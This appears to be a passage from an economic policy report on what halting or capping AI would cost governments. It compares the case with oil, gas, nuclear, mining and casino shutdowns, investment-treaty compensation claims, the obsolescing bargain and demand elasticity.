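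Foreign investors may also be able to use investment treaties, which let a company from one country bring a claim against another country's government before a panel of arbitrators, often without going through the local courts first. The treaties usually cover direct expropriation, where the state takes the property, and indirect expropriation, where the owner keeps the property but the state's actions remove most of its value. Many also require "fair and equitable treatment", a vaguer standard that can cover broken government promises.

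The protection this gives an AI company depends heavily on the treaty. The Legal 500's *Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2025) notes that the standard American treaty covers both direct and indirect expropriation but preserves the state's right to regulate, and that the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada restricts claims for indirect expropriation. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (2023) finds the exceptions in existing treaties too narrow to cover governments' reasons for regulating AI. The closest precedent may be Huawei's 2022 claim against Sweden, which had excluded the Chinese company from its 5G phone network on security grounds. Huawei alleged expropriation, discrimination and unfair treatment, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Turning Up the Heat on Tech Investors* (2024).

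Investment treaties protect investments, so a company that sells AI over the internet from its home country probably has no claim when a customer's government bans it. If the company has built a data center there, it may have a claim, provided a treaty applies. The United States has no such treaty with Britain, Germany or Japan, but a company can sometimes qualify for protection by investing through a subsidiary in a third country. The law firm Quinn Emanuel already describes AI data centers as unusually exposed to government action and sets out steps that investors and lenders can take before a dispute becomes foreseeable.

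### Germany's reactors and an Italian oil field

Germany's exit from nuclear power is a good test of what a government pays when it shuts down working, privately owned plants. In 2002 the government allotted each plant a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce. In 2010 it extended the plants' lives. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament reversed the extension and set a closing date for each plant.

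The utilities sued for about €19 billion, according to newspaper reports cited by Clean Energy Wire. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that the closures were not an expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing. It largely upheld the law but found that the companies were entitled to produce nearly all the electricity allotted to them in 2002, or to receive compensation for it. They could also claim for money they had spent relying on the 2010 extension, but not for the profit they would have made in the extra years.

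Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, with a ceiling of about €1 billion. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law had never taken effect and that parliament still hadn't met its obligation (*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). The government settled with all four companies in 2021 for about €2.4 billion: €1,425 million for the Swedish company Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON (World Nuclear News, *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*).

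Vattenfall received the largest payment and, as a foreign investor, was the only company with a treaty claim. In 2012 it asked arbitrators for €4.7 billion. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* records that the case ended without a decision on whether Germany was liable. The treaty claim may have strengthened Vattenfall's position, but the size of the payment doesn't prove this, because Vattenfall also had a lot of unused electricity volume.

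The settlement did not change the closing dates, and the last reactors shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis. For a government considering an AI halt, the basis of the payment is probably more useful than the amount. The state had promised the German companies a specific quantity, and AI companies rarely have such a promise. A government that guaranteed them years of operation to attract data centers would give them a claim that it might later have to pay.

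Italy fared worse at first. In 2014, the British oil company Rockhopper paid about €36 million for companies that held an exploration permit for the Ombrina Mare field in the Adriatic and had applied to produce oil there. Italy had banned drilling near the coast in 2010 but exempted pending applications in 2012. It ended the exemption in 2015 and rejected the Ombrina Mare application a few weeks later. In 2022, arbitrators ordered Italy to pay about €190 million plus interest, more than five times the purchase price. They found that Rockhopper had already earned a right to the production concession under Italian law, according to the case summary *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc*.

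A review committee annulled the award on June 2, 2025, because one arbitrator had failed to disclose his own criminal prosecution in Italy, which Italy was entitled to know about, according to Climate Case Chart's *Rockhopper v. Italy*. Rockhopper's insurance against annulment pays it €31 million, and the company has filed its claim again, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026). A new tribunal was in place by April 2026. Italy has so far avoided the award, but nobody has ruled that its ban was lawful under the treaty.

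### Whether compensation could exceed the lost tax

Let *t* be the share of the industry's income that the treasury collects and *c* the share of the owners' loss that it has to repay. For each 1 of lost income, the government bears

**total loss = *t* + *c* × (1 − *t*)**

If *c* is 1, the total is 1 whatever the tax rate. With full compensation, stopping a private AI company would therefore cost the government as much as stopping a state oil company with the same income, even though the government had collected so little tax from the AI company.

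Compensation exceeds the lost tax when *c* is greater than *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). For the private oil company, with *t* at 75 percent, the government would have to pay the owners more than three times what they lost, which is hardly plausible. For the domestic AI company in the table, paying the owners 9 percent of their loss is enough. If the company paid the full 21 percent tax rate, the threshold would be 27 percent.

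Germany paid about 13 percent of what its utilities reportedly claimed. At that rate, compensation for the AI company in the table would be 11.6, compared with 8.4 in lost tax. For a company paying the full 21 percent, compensation would be about 10, roughly half the lost tax. Claims are usually larger than real losses, so Germany probably repaid more than 13 percent of what the companies lost, and even a modest settlement could cost a government as much as the lost tax.

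The size of an owner's claim depends heavily on how a court or tribunal measures the loss. The data center described earlier cost $100 million and earns $30 million a year for five years. If a government closes it after two years, the lost income is worth about $75 million at a 10 percent interest rate. At a 21 percent tax rate, about $16 million of that is lost tax and about $59 million is the owner's loss. But if the chips have fallen in price as quickly as the A100 did, the owner could have sold them for perhaps $40 million before the halt. An owner who can prove future profits therefore has a much larger claim than one who can prove only the equipment's resale value.

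Treaty tribunals have sometimes awarded compensation for future profits even when a project never opened. Pakistan lost a $6 billion case over a copper and gold mine, and the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (2026) attributes $4 billion of that to future profits, although the mine had never operated. AI developers that lose money would have trouble proving their future profits with the same confidence. The cloud companies that rent them computing power might find it easier, because they can use a signed ten-year contract to show exactly what they expected to receive, unless the contract lets the customer leave when a government bans the business.

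The Columbia center, which wants to abolish this kind of arbitration, argues that the threat of claims has led governments to delay, weaken or abandon rules. That is plausible for a small country facing a wealthy company. It is less plausible for the United States, where the case law suggests that the government would owe fairly little compensation for a general halt and would probably lose more in tax revenue. Countries are most exposed if they have signed broad treaties, attracted foreign data centers with promises and taxed them lightly.

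### When the foreign owner buys the rest of the economy

A country that imports its AI would lose little corporate tax by halting it, and the foreign seller probably has no local investment to claim compensation for. That could change if the foreign owner gradually buys up local capital, as it does in Wossnig's simulation.

The model contains 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, and it runs for 600 periods. Every payment is recorded as someone else's receipt. Robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over cognitive work. The AI's owner charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about 13 percent of the economy's output once AI has spread. Local businesses pay this markup as a license fee and deduct it from their taxable profits, so corporate tax doesn't capture it. Wossnig chose the size of the markup as an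 illustration and acknowledges that AI laboratories currently lose money.

| Tax in the importing country | Revenue, share of output | Capital owned abroad at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15 percent on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10 percent on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30 percent on license fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The tax on robots doesn't cover the license fee either. The levy on AI revenue raises the same amount wherever the servers are, but an owner who can book the license fee in another country pays less.

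The last column depends on what the owner does with the fees. In the basic model, the rest of the world doesn't buy goods from the country, so the owner spends the money on shares in local businesses. If the owner takes all of it out as goods instead, foreign ownership falls to zero, but output is about 30 percent lower because less money stays in the country to be invested. Foreign ownership can therefore range from zero to 69 percent while the markup stays constant. In versions where the markup or AI's share of the economy grows, it reaches 82 to 99 percent.

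Wossnig doesn't discuss halting AI, but the longer a government waited to do so, the more local businesses would gain investment-treaty protection. The country would also have lost much of the tax it could have collected from domestic shareholders.

Wossnig values the owner's future license fees at about 2.2 years of the country's output. Compensating the owner for just a tenth of that would cost 22 percent of a year's output, or about six years of revenue from the levy on AI. The owner might never win such a claim, though, since the fees belong to a company abroad.

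Taxing the fees early makes a later halt harder in one way, because the treasury would lose the tax revenue. But it also makes a halt easier, because it lowers the value of the owner's future fees, to about 1.3 years of output under the heaviest taxes in the simulation, and leaves the owner less money to buy local businesses. A government that thinks it may one day need to stop AI therefore has a reason besides revenue to tax foreign AI.

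### Public shares in AI

Senator Sanders's bill would transfer half the stock of large AI companies to a public fund. If one of these companies earns 100 before tax and pays the full 21 percent, half of the remaining 79 belongs to the fund, so a halt would lose the public 60.5 instead of the 21 in tax alone. In return, the government would get a say in how the company is run, perhaps enough to order a slowdown through the board, and only the other shareholders could claim compensation.

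Courts may strike down the plan. The law professor Ilya Somin argues at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that taking half of a company's stock is plain confiscation, so the government would have to pay for it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that calling the transfer a tax doesn't solve the problem. If they are right, the government would have to pay full price for shares that could become worthless if it later halted AI.

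A public fund that invested AI tax revenue outside the AI industry would make stopping AI easier. Bloomberg Tax's *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource* (2024), by the tax lawyer Andrew Leahey, proposes taxing AI models by their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, and investing the money for the public. Leahey argues that AI companies extract human knowledge, which everyone owns, much as oil companies extract oil. Alaska has saved part of its oil money since 1976 and paid each resident $1,702 in 2024. If an AI fund like this bought shares in farms, railways and foreign companies, it would keep earning after AI stopped.

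The details of the proposal are weaker than the idea. Leahey suggests a starting rate of millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and expects tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model. At a millionth of a penny per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would raise only $10,000. Raising even $10 million would require a rate of a thousandth of a penny. Developers could also reduce the tax by building smaller models. Leahey describes Alaska's fund as financed by a tax on extraction, but the state's constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into it. Alaska collects those royalties because it owns the oil, and no government has a comparable title to human knowledge.

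Most known government holdings are minority stakes, and many are in chip makers rather than AI developers. The US government acquired about 10 percent of Intel in August 2025, and Taiwan's National Development Fund has long held around 6 percent of TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips. Gulf states have also backed AI developers directly. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up its own AI company, Humain, in 2025. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar bought into Anthropic the same year.

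Norway may have more at stake in AI than any other oil exporter. It put its oil money into shares so that it wouldn't have to depend on oil, and its savings fund now owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares on average, including large holdings in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. In a stress test published in 2025, the fund's managers estimated that a collapse in AI share prices could cut its value by about a third. Annual spending from the fund follows its value, so a loss of that size would eventually cut the fund's contribution to Norway's budget by about a third too. A halt to AI in the United States could cost Norway more than stopping its oil production for a year would.

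## Whether the business can move, and who gains when one country stops

An American halt would hurt Norway as a shareholder, but it would help anyone with working data centers elsewhere, because customers would need a new supplier. How much revenue a government recovers when it ends a halt depends partly on how much of the industry has left. An oil field can't move, whereas an AI business has several parts, some of which can move much faster than others.

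### What can leave and what can't

Buildings and power connections hardly move, and they are slow to replace. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. It estimates that getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Each year of delay costs an American data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, while losing the usual state tax breaks would cost it $338 million. An owner who abandons a connected site therefore gives up more than most tax incentives are worth.

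An owner can unplug AI chips and fly them to another country, but this takes some effort. The United States requires government approval to export advanced chips to restricted buyers, and the chips need a building with power when they arrive. If no such building is ready, they lose value in a warehouse.

Computing work can move without the chips. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes how the largest cloud companies can shift work between regions in real time to use cleaner electricity, and notes that the region they leave loses the revenue. They could also shift work in response to a tax or a cap. They would still need spare chips elsewhere, and some work has to stay close to its users because the law requires it or because a product, such as a self-driving car, needs faster responses than a distant server can provide.

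Model weights are files, so a developer can quickly copy them to a foreign data center unless the government forbids it. Engineers take longer to move because they have families and need visas, but when they leave, the government loses the income tax they paid.

Companies can move profits on paper to countries with lower taxes, which costs governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Google pays more than 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States, although the country provides less than half of its revenue. A 15 percent global minimum tax was supposed to limit profit shifting, but it will go ahead without applying to American multinationals. An American company can also move its legal residence abroad, but American law still treats it as American if its old shareholders own at least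 80 percent of the new foreign parent.

Next year's investment is the easiest part of the business to move because it is still only a plan. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data center projects worth more than $156 billion in 2025, according to research cited by the World Bank. In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centers (Quaglione 2026, *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers*). Developers have mostly responded to opposition by choosing friendlier states, and other countries want to attract them too. India offers foreign data center operators a tax holiday until 2047, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think could save a 100-megawatt data center more than half a billion dollars. But a blocked project doesn't always go elsewhere. Local opposition stopped Google's plan for a data center in Luxembourg in 2022, and the plan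 was moving forward again by 2026.

Oil companies can take their future investment elsewhere too. In *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) describe how foreign companies responded when Canada introduced its National Energy Program to gain more control over its oil. The companies moved their drilling rigs out of Canada, canceled new investments, got the US government's help and defeated the program. Canada still had the oil, so it could invite the companies back or find others to drill. A country that loses its AI investment has less to attract companies with, because it is left with only an empty building and a power connection.

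### The obsolescing bargain

In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the American economist Raymond Vernon explained why governments so often turned against the foreign companies they had invited in. One reason is the temptation Boadway and Keen describe, to promise low taxes before an investment and break the promise afterwards. Another is that the company at first has skills the host country lacks, but local people learn to run the mine or oil field themselves. The government can then demand a share of the business or seize it. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, and it became a standard explanation for the wave of oil and mining nationalizations in the 1970s.

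The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* applies the idea to AI. Its chapter *AI's Political Impact* points out that data centers and chip plants need large investments in one place, so their owners lose bargaining power once they have built them. The host can then raise the tax rate it promised, reopen the terms for land or power, require companies to keep data in the country or, in extreme cases, take the assets. Companies expect this, so they may make shorter commitments and transfer less knowledge. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly argue that a government can more easily regulate and inspect a company that has sunk money into its country than one that serves it from another continent.

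A company's threat to leave has no force against a government that wants to halt AI permanently, because that government has already decided to do without the business. The threat matters for caps, temporary stops and taxes, where the government wants the company to stay.

But a government's stronger position may not last long with data centers, because most of the money goes into equipment that owners replace every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Suppose a company spends $80 million on chips that last five years and $20 million on a data center building that lasts 20, and both lose value evenly. After five years, the chips are worth nothing, the building is worth $15 million, and the company has to decide whether to spend another $80 million in the country. An oil company that spent the same $100 million on wells lasting 20 years would still have $75 million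 tied up there and could keep pumping without a new investment.

Owners will keep running old chips at prices too low to justify buying new ones. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that Nvidia H100 chips already paid for cost about $0.054 to run per petabyte of data their memory delivers, while buying and running new chips in 2026 costs about $0.174. If the market price is just high enough to attract new chips, the old ones earn $0.12 of quasi-rent on every $0.174 of sales. As in the first data center example, a heavy tax on that quasi-rent would leave the old chips running, but nobody would replace them. The paper projects that the full cost of new chips in 2027 will be about twice the cost of running the old ones. If the market price fell accordingly, the quasi-rent would shrink from about 70 percent of the price to about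 half.

The power connection restores some of the government's bargaining power. If the owner had to wait two years for another site, the delay would cost roughly $1.1 billion on a $10 billion data center, so the owner might accept a large tax increase to stay. However, owners know years in advance when they will need new chips, and one who distrusts the government can prepare another site while the old chips are still bringing in revenue. Lenders also have reason to worry about this. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that if chips change quickly or demand moves to another region, a data center may stop being useful before its owner has paid off the loans.

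The historical evidence also suggests that AI companies will keep more bargaining power than oil companies did. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. It did not find the steady shift of power to the host that is well documented in mining and oil. Where technology kept changing and companies ran production across many countries, the bargain became obsolete very slowly, and the company's power could even grow. Eden and colleagues explain that a host will hesitate to demand more from a company that keeps bringing new investment and technology. Data centers fit that description better than they fit Vernon's mines. However, Kobrin measured bargaining power by how much of a subsidiary the parent company was able to own, which is only indirect evidence about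 taxes or shutdowns. Kobrin also notes that oil doesn't always follow Vernon's pattern, since oil companies regained some power when production moved into deep water and required more advanced technology.

American states show both halves of Vernon's bargain. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity* describes a secretive competition in which companies play states and localities against each other before choosing a site. Afterwards the state has more bargaining power. Virginia, for example, began taxing the electricity of data centers it had attracted with tax breaks. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that states should have to honor the tax and permit terms they promised to projects that have committed capital. Developers would have less need for such a rule if they could easily leave. Foreign investors may already have this protection. *Obsolescence of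 the obsolescing bargain* (Sauvant and Wells, 2021) points out that investment treaties now shield them from forced renegotiation.

### How a cut in oil production pays for part of itself

When a country produces less oil, the world price rises, and the country earns more on each barrel it still sells. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much less people buy when the price goes up. At an elasticity of −0.2, a 10 percent price rise reduces purchases by 2 percent. Conversely, if supply falls by 2 percent, the price has to rise by about 10 percent to reduce purchases to match.

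Suppose a country that produces 10 percent of the world's oil cuts its output by 10 percent, and no other producer responds.

1. World supply falls by 1 percent.
2. The price rises by about 5 percent.
3. The country sells 90 percent as much oil at 105 percent of the old price, so its revenue is 0.90 × 1.05 = 94.5 percent of what it was.

The country loses 5.5 percent of its revenue instead of 10 percent. If the world spent 100 on oil before the cut, the country's revenue falls from 10 to 9.45, while its competitors' revenue rises from 90 to 94.5. If competitors replaced half the cut, the price would rise by only 2.5 percent and the country would lose nearly 8 percent of its revenue.

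If all producers cut output by 2 percent together, the price rises by about 10 percent and their revenue by 7.8 percent (0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078).

If competitors don't respond, a small production cut raises revenue for those making it when their share of world supply is larger than the price elasticity of demand, ignoring the minus sign. At an elasticity of −0.2, a country or a group needs more than 20 percent of world supply.

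### Whether a cap on AI would do the same

A cap on computing would also raise the price of the computing that remained, but demand for computing seems more sensitive to price than demand for oil. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects estimates of price elasticities of demand for cloud computing, given without the minus sign. A study of Amazon's early cloud service found an elasticity of 1.2 in 2013. More recent studies found 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, and about 0.5 in a market where customers could choose between fixed and fluctuating prices. None of these studies covers AI computing in particular.

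In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used daily price differences between companies that run the same AI model, mostly on the marketplace OpenRouter, and found a price elasticity of demand just above one. That probably overstates how sensitive AI customers as a group are to price, because some of those who left an expensive seller bought the same model from a cheaper one. A cap on the whole industry would not give them that option.

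The table shows what a 10 percent cut in computing would do to the revenue of the capped data centers at three elasticities from this range. It uses the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI computing.

| Who cuts computing by 10 percent | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country | +8.0% | +1.3% | −2.5% |
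| The United States alone | +3.5% | −1.6% | −4.4% |
| A host with 5 percent of the world's computing | −9.1% | −9.4% | −9.6% |

The United States is in a much stronger position than any single oil producer and could cap computing with little or no loss of industry revenue. A small host country would lose almost the full 10 percent.

The American treasury would gain less than the AI industry would. An oil exporter collects most of the higher price from foreigners, but much of the extra money for American AI would come from American businesses, which would deduct it from their taxable profits. If those businesses pay the same tax rate as the AI companies, the treasury would gain nothing from their extra spending.

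The effect would probably also change over time. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts that small developers will be very sensitive to price, and that companies that have built AI into their software, or use it for medical diagnosis or robots, will be much less sensitive. As those uses grow, a given cut in supply would raise prices more. But other countries would respond by adding their own computing capacity. If the world's capacity grows as fast as quarterly additions have, about 2.5-fold a year, the new capacity could within a month replace the whole output of a country that hosts 5 percent of the total.

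### Where customers go after a halt

A country that halts has nothing to sell, so a high price can't offset any of its lost revenue and benefits only those still selling.

Switching models would be disruptive for many customers but seldom impossible. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others gave one model over 90 percent of their work. But the most popular model usually kept its lead for only a few months, so customers do switch. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, rival models were still on sale.

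Some of the alternatives are beyond any one government's control because their developers have published the weights. By late 2025, 90 companies were running models on OpenRouter, up from 27 at the start of the year, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar ability. Even so, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80 percent of the text on OpenRouter. Customers evidently consider closed models worth the higher price, so a country whose developers lead might win some of them back after a short halt, but a long halt would give them time to discover that the cheaper open models are good enough.

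If the United States stopped alone, other countries would not have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted to switch. They have about a quarter of the world's total and are already using it. At first, they would gain mostly from much higher prices. If world capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip went to them, they could replace what the United States had switched off in about seven months. In practice, they would also need data centers with enough power to run the chips, which take around two years or more to build, and the American government could restrict exports of chips designed by American companies.

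*Build the cloud here, or China will there*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes the political version of the leakage argument by claiming that obstructing data centers in America "shifts the future" to China. That is at best half right for the next few years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to produce only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, so new data centers would more likely go to the Gulf, Canada or northern Europe, and run on American chips. Chinese developers could gain customers sooner than China gains data centers, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release models that others can run.

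### Why a joint halt is harder to keep than an oil quota

Oil producers earn more when they restrain output together, but OPEC still has trouble making its members comply because each can earn slightly more by cheating. In the example where every producer cuts by 2 percent, a country with 10 percent of the market earns 7.8 percent more if it keeps to the agreement. If it secretly returns to full production, the price falls by about one point, but its gain rises to 9 percent. Cheating therefore adds only about 1 percent to its revenue.

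Under a worldwide AI halt, every government that complied would lose its AI revenue, and one that cheated would have no competitors for the world's customers. Complying would improve safety, but safety brings in no revenue, and other countries would benefit from it whether or not they took part. However, a country that cheated would also increase its own danger, unlike one that pumps too much oil.

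Governments have a financial reason to prefer a joint halt to stopping alone. In the earlier two-year example, stopping AI cost the treasury 14.4 in wealth if one country did it and 2.7 if the whole world did. A joint halt would save each government most of its loss, but none would end up richer than if AI had continued. A joint cap would be the closest equivalent to an OPEC quota, and it could raise the industry's revenue if the elasticity is below one.

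An AI agreement would need fewer members than OPEC has. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China hosts 14 percent of advanced AI computing, which brings its combined share with the United States to nearly nine tenths. OPEC has influenced prices for decades with well under half of the world's oil. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead of China, and they propose that allies cooperate on safety research and common rules for reporting incidents. The checkpoints that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 would slow developers down without stopping them. Neither plan includes a halt, so neither would have to deal with a country's temptation to continue while others stop.

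Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that countries hosting AI could gain something like OPEC's power, since taking even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing offline would hurt other countries. Threatening to do so may give a host that power. But the table shows that a host with 5 percent of the market would lose almost all the revenue from whatever it switched off, whereas OPEC's members make money by using their influence.

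### The United States, hosts and buyers

The United States has the most to lose from a halt and the best chance of making one effective, because it hosts most of the computing and is home to the companies that own it. If the halt covered only American soil, some of the gain from higher prices abroad would go to the same companies' foreign data centers, and the US Treasury could tax part of it. That income would reduce the country's loss, but it would also give the companies a reason to rebuild elsewhere. To stop AI rather than move it abroad, the government would also have to restrict exports of chips and model weights.

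A country that mainly hosts data centers for foreign companies would lose much less money by halting AI, but it would achieve very little. The companies could move the work as soon as they found spare chips, and the country's citizens could keep using AI from abroad unless the government banned that too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data center earns nearly $200 million a month in revenue. If the host had granted a tax holiday on profits and charged Virginia's electricity tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would collect at most about $10 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the data center's revenue. Investors' treaty claims could easily cost more than that. The World Bank points out that a government that has built its own data centers in pursuit of "AI sovereignty" is worse off, because it can't relocate and has to absorb the cost of an abandoned project.

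A country that only buys AI has no data centers to lose, but it could lose business from the companies that use AI. If it banned AI, a design firm or software company there would compete against foreign firms that still had it, and might move abroad or lose business to them. Some people would also keep using downloaded models illegally, and the government would collect no tax on that. Without halting AI, the country can still use access to its market to bargain with AI companies. Nigeria suspended Twitter in 2021 and lifted the ban seven months later, after the company largely agreed to its demands. This works less well for a small market when computing power is scarce, because an AI company can sell the same capacity to customers elsewhere.

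Buyers are also exposed to halts they didn't choose. Oil importers store oil in case supply is interrupted, and those in the International Energy Agency must hold at least 90 days' worth of net imports. Buyers can't store AI services. They could keep a copy of an open model and enough chips to run it for hospitals and other essential services, but they would have to buy the chips before a halt and replace them every few years even if no halt came.

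## Cases in which governments stopped a paying industry

No government has halted AI generally, so evidence on how governments cope financially with closing an industry has to come from other industries and from one short recall. An oil state usually owns its oil and can leave it in the ground to sell later. Industries with only one of these features, or neither, help show which matters more.

| Case | Can the product wait? | Who owned it | Share of public revenue before | How the stop ended |
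|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen gas field, Netherlands | Yes | A state company 40%, Shell and ExxonMobil 60% | About 5%, counting all Dutch gas | A law made it permanent in 2024 |
| Cobre Panama copper mine | Yes | Mostly First Quantum, a Canadian company | 3 to 4% | Still closed, with talks announced in November 2026 |
| Macau's casinos | No | Six private companies, three with American parents | More than 80% | Reopened after 15 days in 2020 and 12 days in 2022 |
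| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Anthropic, a private American company | Close to zero | Access returned after 18 days |

### Groningen

The Groningen field in the northern Netherlands began producing gas in 1963. The state held 40 percent of the partnership that ran the field, but received a much larger share of the money through taxes and profit-sharing. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2023 that the state had earned about €360 billion from the field, while Shell and ExxonMobil had earned about €65 billion.

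Gas extraction from the Groningen field in the Netherlands caused earthquakes. The strongest, in August 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6, and in January 2013 the mining regulator advised cutting production as quickly as possible. The minister responsible ordered studies first, and the field produced about 54 billion cubic meters that year, more than in 2012. Gas brought the state around €15 billion in 2013, when the government was struggling to keep its deficit below the European Union's limit of 3 percent of GDP. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the state and the companies had put money ahead of the safety of the people living above the field. Of the cases in this section, this one gives the most direct evidence that public revenue delayed a stop, even though gas provided only about a twentieth of the Dutch government's income.

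The government then cut production in steps. After another damaging earthquake in January 2018, it decided to end production by 2030 and later brought the date forward. Regular production stopped on October 1, 2023. Two sites ran at a minimum level during a cold spell the following January, and in April 2024 a law closed the field permanently.

By 2019, gas supplied less than 1 percent of Dutch public revenue. The gas price had roughly halved since 2013, so the production cuts explain only part of the fall in gas revenue. The government didn't need a special tax to replace the money because the economy was recovering and interest costs were falling. A deficit of almost 3 percent of GDP in 2013 had become a surplus by 2017. A government that lost the same revenue in one year, during a recession, would have found it much harder to replace.

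Shell and ExxonMobil agreed in 2018 not to claim compensation for the gas left in the ground, about 450 billion cubic meters. At €20 per megawatt-hour, close to the price at the time, that gas would have sold for almost €90 billion over several decades. The agreement also raised the companies' share of the profit on the remaining production from 10 to 27 percent. An ExxonMobil subsidiary still brought an investment treaty claim against the Netherlands in 2024. In 2023 the government promised the people of Groningen about €22 billion, spread over as long as 30 years, to repair and strengthen houses and support the region's economy.

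The Dutch government held to this decision in 2022, keeping the Groningen field at its minimum output even after Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe and the average price rose above €100 per megawatt-hour. At that price, an extra 10 billion cubic meters from the field would have sold for nearly €10 billion, and the state's 73 percent share would have been about €7 billion before costs. The government could afford to forgo that sum because it was less than 2 percent of public revenue.

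Gas left underground can be extracted later, so in 2022 the Dutch government could still have reversed its decision to end production. It gave up that option when it closed the field permanently. Gas that will never be extracted brings in no more revenue than an hour of unused computing time, so the ability to leave gas for later can't explain why the Netherlands could afford to stop. Better explanations are that gas provided a small share of government revenue and that ten years passed between the first warning and the last day of regular production.

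### Cobre Panama

Panama's largest mine closed because of a court ruling rather than a government decision. In October 2023 the government approved a new contract with First Quantum that guaranteed the state at least $375 million a year. Protesters objected to the terms and to the environmental damage, and blocked roads for weeks. In late November the Supreme Court ruled the contract unconstitutional.

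The guaranteed payment was worth 3 to 4 percent of the central government's revenue. Without it, Panama has lost at least $1.1 billion over three years. First Quantum puts the country's loss at $3.5 billion, according to Newsroom Panama's *The Cobre Panamá Mine* (2026). That figure measures economic activity, including wages and suppliers' sales, and only part of it would have reached the treasury.

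Panama filled the gap mostly by borrowing, which became more expensive. In early 2024 it sold long-term dollar bonds at interest rates close to 8 percent. In March the rating agency Fitch cut its debt rating below investment grade, citing the mine's closure as one reason. The lost payments alone were too small to cause this. The mine had accounted for about 5 percent of GDP, so its closure also reduced other tax revenue, and the government was already running a large deficit.

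Panama still has the copper, but it can't quickly make up the income lost while the mine is closed. The mine can process only so much ore a year and had about three decades of copper left, so a year's closure moves a year's income to the end of the mine's life, much as reservoir pressure delays the oil from a reopened well. At an interest rate of 8 percent, $375 million received 30 years late is worth about $37 million today, so Panama loses about nine tenths of the value of that year's income. Copper rose from about $8,400 a ton in late 2023 to more than $13,000 in January 2026, but this did little to offset the loss because the closed mine could sell only some concentrate it had already produced.

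Because the mine was foreign-owned, closing it also exposed Panama to a compensation claim. First Quantum went to arbitration and claimed about $20 billion, more than 50 times the guaranteed annual payment. Panama's government had collected a modest amount from the mine and now faced a claim for most of the mine's value. A government that halted lightly taxed foreign data centers might be in the same position. In 2025 First Quantum dropped one case and suspended another to allow talks. Panama has not paid compensation, and President José Raúl Mulino wants any agreement to end the remaining proceedings.

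Mulino announced formal negotiations in November 2026. Newsroom Panama reports that the government insists on national ownership of the minerals, independent oversight and a closure plan that the company pays for. It has also considered creating a state mining company as a partner. The mine scored 88 percent for compliance in an audit completed in June. On November 23 the president's office said the two sides would hold their first official meeting, but the government cautioned that this didn't mean a decision was near (The Straits Times, *Panama government, First Quantum restart negotiations on Cobre Panama mine*, 2026).

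First Quantum's shares rose 8.2 percent on news of the talks, adding roughly $1.4 billion to the company's value in a morning. That gain is more than Panama has lost in guaranteed payments in three years, which gives an idea of how much more the company had at stake than the treasury.

### Macau

Macau, a Chinese territory near Hong Kong, depended on its casinos about as heavily as Kuwait depends on oil. In 2019 its government collected about 113 billion patacas ($14 billion) in gambling taxes. The government closed every casino for 15 days in February 2020, with about a day's notice, and again for 12 days in July 2022, even though casinos can't store their business and sell it later, as oil producers can with oil left in the ground.

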